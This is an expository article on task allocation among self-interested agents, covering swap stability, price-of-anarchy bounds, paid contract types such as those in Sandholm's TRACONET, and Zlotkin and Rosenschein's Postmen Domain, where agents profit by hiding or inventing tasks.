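A similar pattern exists for every k. The 2^k districts are numbered in order around a circle, and driver i gets the districts 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(k−1) places after district i. No two drivers share more than one district, because the gaps between these powers of two are all different, so the allocation is stable. Each driver visits k districts when one would be enough, so the total cost is exactly k times the optimum.

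This pattern is very unfavourable because each driver's tasks lie on k separate roads and each district's tasks belong to k different drivers. Real maps have roads between districts and tasks along the way. On Moyaux and Marcon's small problems, with roughly two cities per salesman, the median result of trading was 11% to 20% above the equal-number optimum, compared with 100% in the worst case for two tasks each.

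### Drivers who would swap for nothing

All these examples depend on a driver refusing a swap that leaves his own route the same length. Suppose that, in the example with three districts, B gives A his task in district 2 in return for A's task in district 1. A now drives 2L. B and C now each have tasks in districts 1 and 3, so they can make a swap that saves each of them 2L. The two swaps bring the total down to 6L.

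*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* distinguishes the strict rule, under which a swap must benefit both agents, from the weak rule, under which one must gain and the other must not lose. The weak rule helps the three drivers only because B's routes are equally long. If handing over a task takes any effort, B ends up slightly worse off and refuses the swap. *Graphical One-Sided Markets with Exchange Costs* (2023) models such effort as a cost that an agent pays when it exchanges one item for another. Even a cost of one cent would keep the drivers at 12L, although each would gain almost 2L from the three-way exchange.

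A slight change to the map has the same effect without any such cost. Suppose the two tasks in each district are a short distance δ apart, each driver's own two tasks are 2L − δ apart by road, and all other pairs of tasks in different districts are 2L apart. These distances still obey the triangle inequality. Each driver now travels 4L − δ, and B's favour to A would lengthen his route to 4L. The total is 12L − 3δ, and the optimum is 6L + 3δ. If δ is one hundredth of L, the ratio is 1.985. The same change works for larger k, so the price of anarchy is still k under the weak rule, although these examples only approach it.

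### Why the swaps come to an end

Swapping has to end because each swap lowers the total route length, even under the weak rule, where a swap might shorten only one of the two routes. The maximum number of swaps depends on the map. In the district examples with tasks side by side, a route's length is always 2L times the number of districts on it, so it can shrink at most k − 1 times. Every strict swap shortens two routes, so there can be at most m(k − 1)/2 of them, or seven in the example with seven drivers. On a map where all distances are whole metres, each strict swap saves at least two metres. The total starts no higher than 2D and ends no lower than 2D/k, so there can be at most D(1 − 1/k) strict swaps.

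*Reforming an Unfair Allocation by Exchanging Goods* (2024) shows that agents who value each good separately can make at most q(q − 1)/2 exchanges, where q is the number of goods in the market. This limit does not depend on distances. It holds because an agent only replaces a good with one it values more. The argument fails for drivers, because the distance a task adds depends on the rest of the route. A driver may give away a distant task and want it back once he has another task near it.

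The equal-number optimum also remains stable under the weak rule, so the price of stability is still 1. But the drivers may not reach it, and where they end up can depend on the order of their swaps. In the single-item market of Beynier and colleagues, agents who start from the same allocation can end with average ranks that differ by a factor of almost 2, depending on which swaps they make first.

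### What equal numbers can cost

The bound k excludes the distance added by the equal-number rule, because the optimum it uses obeys that rule. In the earlier example with nine salesmen and a distant cluster, the rule made the total five times as long, and the factor can be higher when each driver has more tasks. If m tasks are right beside the depot and the other m(k − 1) are all at one spot at distance L, then without the rule one driver can again make the only long trip, for a total of about 2L.

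When each of the m drivers has k tasks, a driver avoids the long trip only if all his tasks are beside the depot, and there are enough such tasks for at most m/k drivers. With nine drivers and three tasks each, three drivers can stay near the depot and the other six must make the long trip, so the total distance is about six times the unrestricted optimum. With ten tasks each, all nine must make the trip and the factor is almost nine. The factor can never exceed m, because no driver's route is longer than the unrestricted optimum.

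The same argument covers every allocation, stable or not, so the losses from the rule and from failed trades together stay within a factor of m rather than multiplying to km. For five and nine salesmen, the bound allows totals up to 400% and 800% above the optimum, far more than the 30% and 60% that Moyaux and Marcon measured.

A factor close to the number of drivers also appears in work on fair delivery, where drivers need not hold equal numbers of orders. Hosseini and Schierreich (2025), in *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, study orders on a network without loops, served from one hub. They call an allocation non-wasteful if no order can move to another driver in a way that shortens the first driver's route without lengthening the second's. If all road sections have the same length, the total distance in the worst non-wasteful allocation of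 q orders among m drivers is m(q − m + 1)/q times the minimum. For 9 drivers and 90 orders, this ratio is 8.2.

In the example that proves it, one long road runs from the hub and splits at its end into m short branches. Each driver serves one branch, so all of them drive the whole long road. Giving every order to one driver minimises the total distance on every map in the model, but Hosseini and Schierreich reject that solution as very unfair. They look for allocations that minimise the heaviest workload, even if this adds some distance.

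### Swap games without a limit

*Peer Effects and Stability in Matching Markets* (Bodine-Baron, Lee and colleagues, 2011) studies another swap game, in which students swap places between university houses with fixed capacities. Students care about the quality of their house and about having friends there. If the houses are full and all students agree on their quality, the best allocation is stable, as it is for the drivers. But the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large, even with only four students and two houses.

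The drivers' worst case is bounded because the length of a route through k tasks is always between 2/k times and twice the sum of the tasks' distances. The value of a friendship has no similar limits. When every friendship counts the same, and the houses have equal size or equal quality, Bodine-Baron and colleagues find a bound of 1 + 2(h − 1)γ, where h is the number of houses and γ is the largest share of friendships that any allocation can keep within houses. This bound does not depend on the number of students, just as k does not depend on the number of drivers.

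In *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2019) study agents of several types who swap positions in a network to have more neighbours of their own type. Two agents swap only if both strictly gain. With three or more types, the price of anarchy is unbounded, and the example resembles the three districts. Agents sit around a ring, and each wants the next agent's place, but the next agent would gain nothing from the swap. No agent has a neighbour of its own type, although another arrangement would give every agent one. With two types of equal size, the price of anarchy lies between about 2.06 and 4.

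Some of these games have no stable allocation. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for five red and five blue agents on a small tree-shaped network, where every arrangement leaves two agents who want to swap. A swap in these games changes the neighbourhoods of agents who took no part in it, so the total can fall even though both traders gain. The drivers don't have this problem because their swaps change only the two routes involved.

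## Dispatch centres that pay each other to take deliveries

Agents who can pay each other do not need a swap that shortens both their routes. One can take over another's task for a fee, as a haulage firm does when it makes a delivery for a competitor. Sandholm (1993) built a prototype of such a market, TRACONET (Transportation Cooperation Net), in which the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries automatically.

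Each centre is responsible for the deliveries from certain factories and has its own vehicles, with limits on load, route length and driving time. The centres' operating areas overlap, so one centre can often make another's delivery more cheaply. Unlike Moyaux and Marcon's salesmen, who all leave from the same depot, the centres have different locations and vehicles, so the same list of deliveries can cost one centre more than another.

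### Two marginal costs and a price between them

Suppose that centre i has the deliveries X and wants to hand over some of them, the set T, to centre j, which has the deliveries Y. If c_i and c_j are the two centres' route costs, the deal has two effects:

- Centre i saves c_i(X) − c_i(X \ T), where X \ T is what remains of X without T.
- Centre j has an extra cost of c_j(Y ∪ T) − c_j(Y), where Y ∪ T is Y together with T.

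The centres make the deal if i's saving is larger than j's extra cost. Any price between those two amounts leaves both centres better off. Whatever the price, the total cost falls by i's saving minus j's extra cost, because j receives exactly what i pays.

This rule solves the example with four tasks on a line. A has the tasks at 1 and 10 and walks 20, while B has those at 11 and −11 and walks 44. If A takes the task at 11, its route grows by 2 and B's shrinks by 22. If a unit of distance costs a unit of money, both gain when B pays A more than 2 and less than 22. The total distance falls from 64 to 44, which is the unrestricted optimum. With paid one-for-one swaps, it could not fall below 46.

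At a price of 12, halfway between the two limits, each agent ends up 10 better off. A walks 22 and receives 12, so its net cost falls from 20 to 10. B walks 22 and pays 12, so its net cost falls from 44 to 34. The net costs would be the same if A instead paid B 10 to take both of A's tasks.

### Bids that turn into losses

TRACONET uses the contract net protocol, which Smith and Davis developed around 1980 for cooperating sensors. Sandholm added prices, so that competitors could use it too. In the simplest version, a trade goes as follows.

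1. A centre picks at random one of its deliveries that ends in another centre's main area. It announces the delivery to the centres that operate there, together with the highest price it would pay, which is its estimated saving.
2. Each of these centres works out its extra cost. If this is below the announced price, the centre sends a bid.
3. After a fixed waiting time, the first centre checks that the trade would still save it money. It then gives the delivery to the lowest bidder and tells the others that they have lost.
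4. The winner adds the delivery to its routes.

Bids are binding, and a centre can have several open at once. This speeds up trading but makes the extra cost of a delivery uncertain, because it depends on which other deliveries the centre wins or gives away in the meantime. On the line, suppose A offers to take the task at 11 for a payment of 12 while it still has the task at 10. Before B replies, A hands the task at 10 to a third agent. Going to 11 now adds 20 to A's route instead of 2, but A must still do the task for 12, so it loses 8.

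A cautious centre could calculate its extra cost for every combination of open bids it might win and charge the highest figure. This is slow because each combination requires a new set of routes. In the tests, Sandholm's centres assumed that none of their open bids would succeed and used quick approximations of their route costs, so they made some trades at a loss. In one pair of runs, he compared this with a stricter rule that allowed each centre only one open announcement and one open bid at a time. Under the stricter rule, costs fell more slowly per round, but no centre's costs ever rose.

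Cooperative robots can have the same difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) lets robots bid for tasks that other robots already have and give up one of their own in return. The auction accepts only the best bid in each round, because two bids that would each improve the plan can make it worse together. In simulated disaster relief, the method raised the expected value of a mission by up to 15% in one comparison with other ways of planning for uncertain tasks, and by up to 18% in another. Neither comparison measures how much the swaps contributed.

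Sandholm tested TRACONET on a week of real deliveries by five dispatch centres in Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another. The price was always halfway between the announced maximum and the winning bid. He reports considerable savings compared with the centres' own initial plans, which came from a fast approximate method. He had no optimal plan for comparison, so we don't know how much more the centres could have saved.

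### Contracts for one task, several tasks or several agents

Payments do not ensure a good result if agents can hand over only one task at a time. Suppose m agents share a depot and each has two deliveries in the same distant building. An agent who hands over one delivery still has to go there for the other, so the handover saves nothing. All m agents make the trip when one would be enough, and the total distance is m times the unrestricted optimum. With a shared depot and no limits on loads, no division of the tasks can exceed m times the optimum, so the price of anarchy for single-task contracts with payments is exactly m.

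An agent who can hand over both deliveries at once saves the whole trip. Sandholm had already noticed this in 1993. Some versions of TRACONET announced two deliveries together if their destinations were next to each other on a route and removing both saved much more than removing one. In 1998 he set out four simple types of contract and a fifth that combines them, all of which can include payments.

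| Contract | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| Single-task, or original (O) | one task, from one agent to another |
| Cluster (C) | several tasks, from one agent to another |
| Swap (S) | one task in each direction between two agents |
| Multi-agent (M) | single tasks among three or more agents |
| OCSM | any number of tasks among any number of agents |

Each simple type of contract can improve some divisions that the other three cannot. For example, a swap helps when two centres each have one truck with room for one delivery, and each centre's delivery costs it 2 but would cost the other only 1. Neither truck can take a second delivery, so the centres cannot use single-task or cluster contracts, but a swap lowers the total cost from 4 to 2.

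Now suppose there are three such centres, with the following costs.

| Centre | Delivery a | Delivery b | Delivery c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A starts with delivery a, B with b and C with c, at a total cost of 6. If A and B swap, A's cost falls to 1 but B's rises to 4, so their combined cost rises from 4 to 5. Swapping also raises the combined cost for the other two pairs, and payments cannot help because no swap produces a saving. If all three trade at once, so that A gets b, B gets c and C gets a, the total falls to 3. These costs can arise on an actual map, as distances along a ring road where depots and destinations alternate, separated by gaps of 1 and 2 in turn.

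The three drivers with tasks in three districts, who could not agree on any swap, do not need a three-way contract if they can pay each other. Driver A can pay driver B to take A's task in district 2, where B goes anyway. After two more similar deals, the drivers make three trips instead of six. They were stuck because they could only exchange tasks one for one, without money, whereas the three centres are stuck because their trucks are full.

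Sometimes none of the four simple types is enough. Suppose one centre's truck carries two half-loads, another's carries one full load, and each centre is close to the other's destinations. They should exchange the two half-loads for the full load, but any smaller trade would overload a truck. An OCSM contract allows this exchange, whereas a cluster contract moves tasks in only one direction and a swap contract trades one task for one other.

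### Why OCSM contracts reach the optimum

An OCSM contract can change any division of the tasks into any other in one step, so if the present division is not optimal, a single deal can reach the optimum. This deal lowers the total cost, and the agents can divide the saving so that everyone involved gains. An agent whose costs rise receives more than the increase from the agents whose costs fall.

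Only an optimal division is therefore stable, and the price of anarchy is 1. The agents reach the optimum whichever profitable deals they choose. As with swaps, every deal lowers the total, so any sequence of profitable deals must end, and it can end only at the optimum. In a lecture slide in *Task Allocation Search*, Vidal points out the practical difficulty that nobody knows which deal leads to the optimum, even though it is always one deal away.

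Sandholm also proved that leaving out some of these contracts can make the optimum unreachable. Take any deal that does not split into separate deals among different agents. Suppose each agent in it has a cost of 1 for its present list and 0 for the list it would get, every other agent has a cost of 0 for its present list, and all other lists have a prohibitive cost. Then this deal is the only one that saves money, and without it the agents keep their present lists. The same holds if longer lists must cost more. Adding a large fixed charge for every task makes them cost more without changing which deals save money, because every task always belongs to somebody.

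Road maps produce only some of the possible patterns of costs, so a smaller set of contracts may be enough in practice. When all agents leave from one depot and can carry any load, a deal that gives all the tasks to one agent always reaches the unrestricted optimum, so no other contract is needed. Dispatch centres need more kinds of contract because they have separate depots and limited vehicles.

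Without payments, even unlimited deals guarantee less. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, recounts a result of Endriss and Maudet for agents who accept a deal when it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Once no such deal remains, the division is Pareto optimal, so no change could help one agent without hurting another. But the routes in a Pareto optimal division can still be long in total. If A and B must keep two tasks each, their original division on the line, with a total length of 64, is already Pareto optimal because every alternative lengthens A's route.

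### The number of deals it can take

Each of m tasks can go to any of n agents, so there are n^m possible divisions. Five centres with 20 deliveries have about 95 trillion. An OCSM contract could lead to any of them, so the centres cannot check every contract. There are only (n − 1)m single-task deals from any division, because each task can move to any of the n − 1 other agents. The five centres would have 80 such deals.

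Limiting agents to single-task deals makes each step easy to find, but the number of steps can become enormous. Dunne studied sequences in which every deal must lower the total cost or, in his terms, raise the sum of the agents' utilities. He gives an example with two agents and four items in which the first agent starts with nothing and ends with items 1, 2 and 4. Three transfers would normally be enough, but the agents need seven:

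1. The first agent receives item 1.
2. It receives item 3.
3. It receives item 2.
4. It gives back item 1.
5. It receives item 4.
6. It gives back item 3.
7. It receives item 1 again.

Each transfer raises the sum of the utilities by 1, and at every stage any other transfer would lower it, so no shorter profitable sequence exists. Dunne proves that for m ≥ 7 items, the shortest profitable sequence can have at least (77/256) · 2^m − 2 deals. For 20 items, that is 315,390.

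In this example, an agent's utility rises and falls as it receives more items. Dunne therefore also considers agents whose utility never falls when they receive an extra item. When m, the number of items, is even and at least 14, the shortest sequence can still require (77/128) · 2^(m/2) − 3 deals, or 613 for 20 items. With two agents, the same result holds for unwanted tasks, because giving away a task is like receiving an item.

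Letting larger groups trade does not solve the problem. Dunne describes cases in which k agents can reach a division in one deal, but need exponentially many if each deal can include at most k − 1 of them. If the limit is k − 2, they cannot reach that division at all through profitable deals. Finding out whether a profitable sequence of single-task deals exists is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, even when there are only two agents and neither is ever worse off with more items.

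Dunne admits that his utility functions are highly artificial and unlikely to occur in real applications. A real map also limits the number of deals, as it does for swaps. If distances are whole metres, agents whose routes total 100 km can make at most 100,000 profitable deals. That limit is high, but it does not double with every extra task. Trading can be slow even without such artificial functions. After several hours on a large routing problem, TRACONET had not reached even a local optimum, a point at which no further permitted deal saves money.

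### Which contracts work best when time is short

Agents that cannot wait for the optimum need contracts that save a lot of distance quickly. *Time-Quality Tradeoffs in Reallocative Negotiation with Combinatorial Contract Types* (Andersson and Sandholm, 1999) compares the four simple contract types on a travelling salesmen problem with several self-interested agents. It measures the total saving at the local optimum and the number of contracts the agents tried and made before reaching it.

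Single-task contracts gave the best results when there were many agents relative to the number of tasks, and cluster contracts did when there were few. This is probably because an agent with many tasks often has several in the same area and saves little by handing over just one, while an agent with only one or two tasks can save a whole trip that way. Agents made the most deals with single-task contracts.

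According to a reader's blog post, *47, Time-Quality Tradeoffs in Reallocative Negotiation with Combinatorial Contract Types* (2008), the agents found these deals by essentially exhaustive search, and the paper gives no such procedure for OCSM contracts. The experiment therefore compares the simple types with one another and leaves open how agents would search for the combined contract.

In a follow-up, *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, Andersson and Sandholm (2000) let agents switch between contract types. Switching led to significantly better divisions than any single type could achieve, and did so faster. The best sequences used only single-task and cluster contracts, while swaps and multi-agent contracts quickly led to bad local optima. The number of deals of a given type did not always fall as trading went on, because one deal could make another profitable.

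Swaps also cannot lower the total below the equal-number optimum, but selfish agents who cannot pay each other may have little choice but to swap. In 1997, Golfarelli, Maio and Rizzi designed a negotiation protocol based on task swaps for agents who accept a deal only if they all benefit.

Swaps do much better when each agent's number of tasks is fixed. *K-Swaps* (Zheng and Koenig, 2009) studied robots that had to visit targets in a simulated office building. The robots were cooperative and made any exchange that lowered the team's total cost. Selfish agents who can pay each other would accept the same exchanges if they report their costs honestly and can agree on a price.

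A k-swap consists of k exchanges between pairs of robots, carried out together. In each exchange, one robot gives another a task and may receive one in return. Three robots passing tasks round in a circle make three exchanges, one for each pair. Zheng and Koenig show that for every k there are problems in which a k-swap saves distance but no smaller swap does. In their example, one robot must hand over k tasks at once, like the agents with two deliveries in the same building.

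In the experiments, each robot could take three or four targets, and there were exactly enough targets to fill all the robots. Every robot therefore had the same number of tasks throughout, and a one-swap was an ordinary one-for-one swap. The robots started with either a random division or one from an auction, then repeatedly made the exchange that saved the most. The table shows how far the average total exceeded the optimum for six robots with three targets each, over 25 versions of the building with different doors closed.

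| Starting division | Before trading | One-swaps | Up to two-swaps | Up to three-swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 139% | 25% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Auction of one target at a time | 22% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Larger exchanges almost eliminated the remaining loss, and a good starting division helped nearly as much. After the auction, even single swaps ended only 4% above the optimum. Andersson and Sandholm report poor results for swaps, but the findings are compatible because the optimum here also had to keep every robot's number of tasks the same.

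Calculation time grew quickly with the size of the exchanges. For ten robots with four targets each, starting from a random division, the calculation took 0.03 seconds with one-swaps, half a second with two-swaps and 9 seconds with three-swaps. Zheng and Koenig could not find the optimum for these problems within two hours. The average totals with one-, two- and three-swaps were 39%, 19% and 9% higher than the best average total that any of their methods found.

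Which swap the robots made first also mattered a great deal. In another version, the robots simulated the rest of the trading after each possible exchange and chose the one that led to the lowest final total. With six robots and a random start, this lowered the total for one-swaps from 25% above the optimum to 2% above it. The permitted exchanges were the same, but the robots sometimes passed up the largest immediate saving to save more later.

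### When an agent should refuse a profitable offer

A selfish agent may also pass up an immediate gain in order to do better later. The proof that OCSM contracts reach the optimum assumes that agents accept any deal that leaves them better off. Sandholm did not show that accepting every such deal is an agent's best strategy, and acknowledges that the centres in TRACONET ignore future contracts when they announce, bid or award.

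On the line, suppose B expects a third agent, C, who walks to 12 every day and so passes 11 anyway. If the price is always halfway between the distance B saves and the extra distance the other agent walks, B would pay A 12 to take the task at 11 but would pay C only 11, so B does better to refuse A's offer and wait for C. If C never comes, the total stays at 64.

If B accepts A's offer and C does come, A can pass the task on to C. This saves A 2 and costs C nothing, so A pays C 1. A has earned 11 without walking farther than it did at the start, while C gets 1 instead of the 11 it could have earned from B directly. The total distance is the same whether B deals with A or C, but all three agents have reason to care about the order of the deals. They can also try to get a better price by misstating their costs, which is a central problem in carriers' auctions.

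Agents may also do badly by refusing every deal that makes them worse off for the moment. With single-task contracts, an agent might have to accept a loss now to make a larger saving possible later. Dunne explains that it may still refuse because the later deals may never come, which would make the loss permanent, and because it may be unable to work out whether a profitable sequence exists. He compares the agent to someone who is asked in a chain letter to send money now and is promised much more later.

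## Postmen who can lie about their letters

Sandholm's dispatch centres could misstate their costs to get a better price. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents who lie about the tasks themselves. In their example, two postmen meet at the post office, each with a bag of letters that the other cannot see. Before setting out, they tell each other the addresses on their letters and divide them by a fixed rule that involves no money. A postman who hides a letter or invents one may end up with a shorter walk.

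### How the postmen share the letters

The Postmen Domain is a task-oriented domain, which consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function c. Unlike the dispatch centres, the postmen all have the same cost for the same list of tasks. They can carry any number of letters, so the cost depends only on distance.

A postman who starts with the letters T and carries the letters D after the exchange gains c(T) − c(D), the distance the deal saves him. The postmen consider only the negotiation set, the deals that are individually rational and Pareto optimal. From this set they choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

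*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes a way of bargaining that leads to this deal. Both postmen make offers at the same time, and neither may demand more than he did before. After each round, both work out what share of their own gain they would lose by accepting the other's offer, and the one who would lose the smaller share concedes.

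The result depends on which deals the rule allows:

- A pure deal is a fixed division of the letters. If two divisions are equally good, the postmen toss a coin.
- A mixed deal divides the letters into two piles and sets a probability p. A takes the first pile with probability p and the second pile otherwise, and B takes the other one.
- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one pile contains every letter and the other is empty.

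With a shared depot, sending one postman to every address wastes no distance. Let a and b be the lengths of the postmen's own routes and t the length of the shortest route through all their addresses. Together they save a + b − t. When two gains have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so each postman gains half. A must therefore deliver everything with probability

p = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2t).

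In the example with four tasks on a line, a is 20, and b and t are both 44. A does all the walking with probability 10/44 and B with probability 34/44, so their expected distances are 10 and 34. These equal their net costs when B paid A the halfway price of 12, so the lottery shares the saving in the same way without money.

### A hidden letter on a ring road

In an example from the 1989 paper, the post office stands on a ring road 8 units long. Postman A has one letter for an address 1 unit away in one direction and another for an address 3 units away in the other. Postman B has one letter for the address directly opposite the post office. Each would have to walk 8 units alone, but one postman could deliver all three letters by walking round the ring once. If both are honest and make pure deals, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip.

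Now A hides the letter for the nearby address and claims to have only the other one. He can refuse to visit B's address because that would mean walking 8, more than the 6 he would walk to deliver his declared letter alone. B has to go there anyway and passes A's declared address on the way, so B takes both letters. A then secretly delivers the hidden one.

| Deals | A's report | A's expected distance | B's expected distance | Total |
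|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | honest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pure | hides a letter | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All-or-nothing | honest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All-or-nothing | hides a letter | 4.25 | 5 | 9.25 |

With pure deals, A's lie doubles B's expected distance and adds 2 to the total. With the lottery, the lie backfires because A walks the whole ring with probability 3/8 and otherwise still has to travel a distance of 2 to deliver his hidden letter.

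B never discovers this lie, because he has no reason to ask for a letter he has not heard of. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that postmen can expose a false report only during the negotiation, so B does not watch where A goes afterwards.

### Letters that do not exist

A postman can also invent a letter. Suppose two separate roads lead from the post office to addresses at distances 1 and 2. Both postmen have letters for both addresses, so each would walk 6 alone. With pure deals, one takes the near address and the other takes the far one. They toss a coin to decide who gets which, so each expects to walk 3.

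A now pretends to have another letter, for a house 3 beyond the near address. Delivering it would make B walk 8, more than his own route of 6, so he refuses. A therefore gets the near address and the house, and B gets the far address. A skips the house and walks 2, while B walks 4. The total is still 6, but A is now sure to get the shorter trip.

This is a phantom letter, one that A cannot produce. With pure deals, B cannot discover the lie, because the letter stays on A's list. With the lottery, B has to deliver everything with probability 1/4, and he then discovers the lie when he asks for the letter. A large enough penalty deters A from lying. In this example A would lose even without a penalty, because he walks to both real addresses with probability 3/4, which raises his expected distance from 3 to 4.5.

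A decoy is an invented letter that the postman can produce if asked. In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine him quickly writing a note telling a resident about a prize draw. A penalty for missing letters does not deter him, because B receives a real envelope and has to deliver it.

### Three kinds of route cost

Whether an agent gains by lying depends partly on how the cost of a task changes with the other tasks on the agent's list. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of cost function. Every modular function is also concave, and every concave function is also subadditive.

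| Class | Condition | Where postmen have such costs |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | on every map |
| Concave | c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) whenever X is part of Y | on maps without loops |
| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | on separate roads from the post office with one address each |

Subadditivity means that the route for two combined lists is never longer than the two separate routes added together. This property depends on the postmen returning to the post office. Suppose two addresses lie in opposite directions, each at distance 1 from the post office, and a postman may stop after his last delivery. He walks a distance of 1 to deliver to either address alone, but 3 to deliver to both, because he has to come back past the post office.

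Concavity means that extra letters never add more walking to a long list than to a shorter list that is part of it. On a map without loops, called a tree, a postman walks every road he needs once in each direction. Extra letters add only the roads he does not already use, and a longer list leaves fewer of those.

Loops can break this rule. Suppose three streets run from the post office to the same crossroads, which is also an address. The left street is 4 long and has three addresses, the middle one is 2 long and has one, and the right one is 3 long and has two. A postman with letters for the left street and the crossroads walks out along the left street and back along the middle one, a distance of 6, so a letter for the middle street adds nothing. If he also has letters for the right street, he walks out along the left street and back along the right one, a distance of 7, and a letter for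 the middle street adds 2.

With modular costs, each address adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever else is on the list. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's other example, agents send faxes, and each call has a fixed price and can carry any number of faxes. Two agents with faxes for the same cities save money by dividing the cities between them.

### Which lies can pay

In the table, "yes" means that a lie pays in at least one case, and "no" means that it never does.

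| Route costs | Deals | Hidden letter | Phantom letter | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | pure | yes | yes | yes |
| Subadditive | mixed | yes | only without a penalty | yes |
| Subadditive | all-or-nothing | yes (published as no) | only without a penalty | yes |
| Concave | pure | yes | yes | yes |
| Concave | mixed | yes | no | no |
| Concave | all-or-nothing | yes (published as no) | no | no |
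| Modular | pure | yes | no | no |
| Modular | mixed | yes | no | no |
| Modular | all-or-nothing | yes (published as no) | no | no |

The entries follow Zlotkin and Rosenschein except for hidden letters under all-or-nothing deals, where their theorem is wrong.

Hiding letters is the hardest lie to prevent. A postman can gain from it even with modular costs, as in the example of the two roads to the near and far addresses. If A hides his letter for the near address, he claims that his own route has length 4. The only pure deal that now helps both postmen sends A to the near address and B to the far one. A delivers his hidden letter at the near address and walks 2 instead of an expected 3.

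Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured in 1989 that mixed deals would make every undetectable lie unprofitable, but an example in their 1996 article refutes this. Six addresses are each at distance 1 from the post office, on separate roads. Postmen A and B have five letters each, and four of the addresses are on both lists. If both are honest, each gains 4. If A hides his letter for one of the shared addresses, the rule may choose a deal that gives him, with probability 3/4, a pile of two letters that includes B's letter for that address. Under that deal, he usually visits the address anyway, and his expected gain rises to 4.5.

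### Why invented letters fail on a tree

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993) state in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* that no postman can gain by lying when costs are concave and the postmen use all-or-nothing deals. The proof is short for lies that invent letters.

Suppose A adds decoys to his list. The route he claims as his own grows from a to a′, and the route through all the declared addresses grows from t to t′. Concavity ensures that t′ − t is at most a′ − a, because the decoys are joining a longer list. B's gain is half of a′ + b − t′, so it is at least as large as before, even though he may have to deliver the decoys.

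The postmen must still deliver all the real letters, which takes at least t however they divide the work. Their true gains therefore add up to at most a + b − t, the total they split equally when both are honest. B still gets at least half of that total, so A gets no more than he would by being honest. The same argument covers other mixed deals, and a postman gains no more from phantom letters than from decoys.

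The argument fails on the map with three streets. Suppose A has the letters for the left street and the crossroads, and B has those for the right street. A's route has length 6, B's has length 4, and the combined route has length 7. A invents a letter for the middle street and can produce it if B asks. His own route still has length 6, but the combined route now has length 9.

| A's report | Chance that A delivers everything | A's expected distance | B's expected distance | Total |
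|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9/14 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| With a decoy | 11/18 | 4.28 | 3.50 | 7.78 |

When A has to make the deliveries, he skips the middle street and walks only 7, while B walks 9 when the job falls to him. Most of B's extra distance is therefore wasted. A's saving comes from a small change in the odds.

A decoy on A's own route leaves a unchanged but can increase t, and the formula for p then gives a value closer to 1/2. This lowers A's chance of having to walk if his route is longer than B's, but raises it and hurts him if his route is shorter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that a postman who knows his route is the longer one can always add such a decoy without risk, even if he doesn't know the other postman's addresses.

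### A hidden letter that beats the lottery

The published theorem also covers hidden letters, but a small example contradicts it. Three separate roads lead from the post office, two to addresses at distance 1 and one to an address at distance 3. Postman A has letters for all three addresses and would walk 10 alone. Postman B has letters for the two near addresses and would walk 4 alone. A single route through all three addresses has length 10, so the postmen save 4 together and should gain 2 each.

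Suppose A hides one of his letters for a near address. His own route now appears to be 8, but the combined route is still 10 because B also has a letter for that address. The apparent saving is 2, or 1 for each postman.

| A's report | Chance that A delivers everything | A's expected distance | B's expected distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Hides a letter | 70% | 7.6 | 3.0 | 10.6 |

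The better odds shorten A's expected route by 1. But in the 30% of cases where B delivers the other letters, A still has to deliver the hidden one himself, a trip of length 2 that adds 0.6 on average. The lie therefore saves him 0.4, even though the cost function in this example is modular, the class that allows the fewest profitable lies.

The error in the proof for subadditive costs is that Zlotkin and Rosenschein multiply an inequality by b − a and keep its direction, which is valid only if A's own route is no longer than B's. Their separate proof for concave costs shows that hiding letters cannot raise the gain calculated from A's false list. In the example, this calculated gain falls from 2 to 1, but his true gain is 2.4, since without a deal he would walk 10, not the 8 implied by his false list.

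The proof does work for a postman whose own route is no longer than the other's. Decoys do not help him either, because adding them never lowers his chance of having to walk, even if he also hides letters. So with two postmen and an all-or-nothing deal, only the one with the longer own route can gain by lying, whatever the map. If their own routes are equally long, neither has a reason to lie.

### What the lottery achieves

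The rule finds the shortest route through the addresses that the postmen report, which is the unrestricted optimum if the reports are true. False reports can make the postmen walk farther than necessary, as in all three lottery examples above. A post office could prevent both hidden and invented letters by recording the letters it hands out, but rival firms may not want anyone to see their orders. Some carriers' auctions instead use payments to make honesty worthwhile.

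Even when both postmen report their letters truthfully, the lottery suits only some kinds of work. Each postman must care only about his average distance, because each day one of them walks the whole route and the other stays behind. A postman with a limited bag or working day might be unable to carry or deliver everything. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also note that if both had to wait at the post office until all the letters were delivered, they might prefer to divide the work and finish sooner.

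### More than two postmen

Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, extend the rule to any number of agents. A weighted lottery picks one agent to do everything, and all agents gain equally. Their table is the same as for two agents, with the same error about hidden letters. If a third postman joins the last example with the same two letters as B, hiding a letter lowers A's expected distance from 7.33 to 6.8. Decoys also still work on maps with loops. In their version of the map with three streets, a decoy raises one postman's gain from 2.33 to 2.63 and lowers that of the other two to 1.67.

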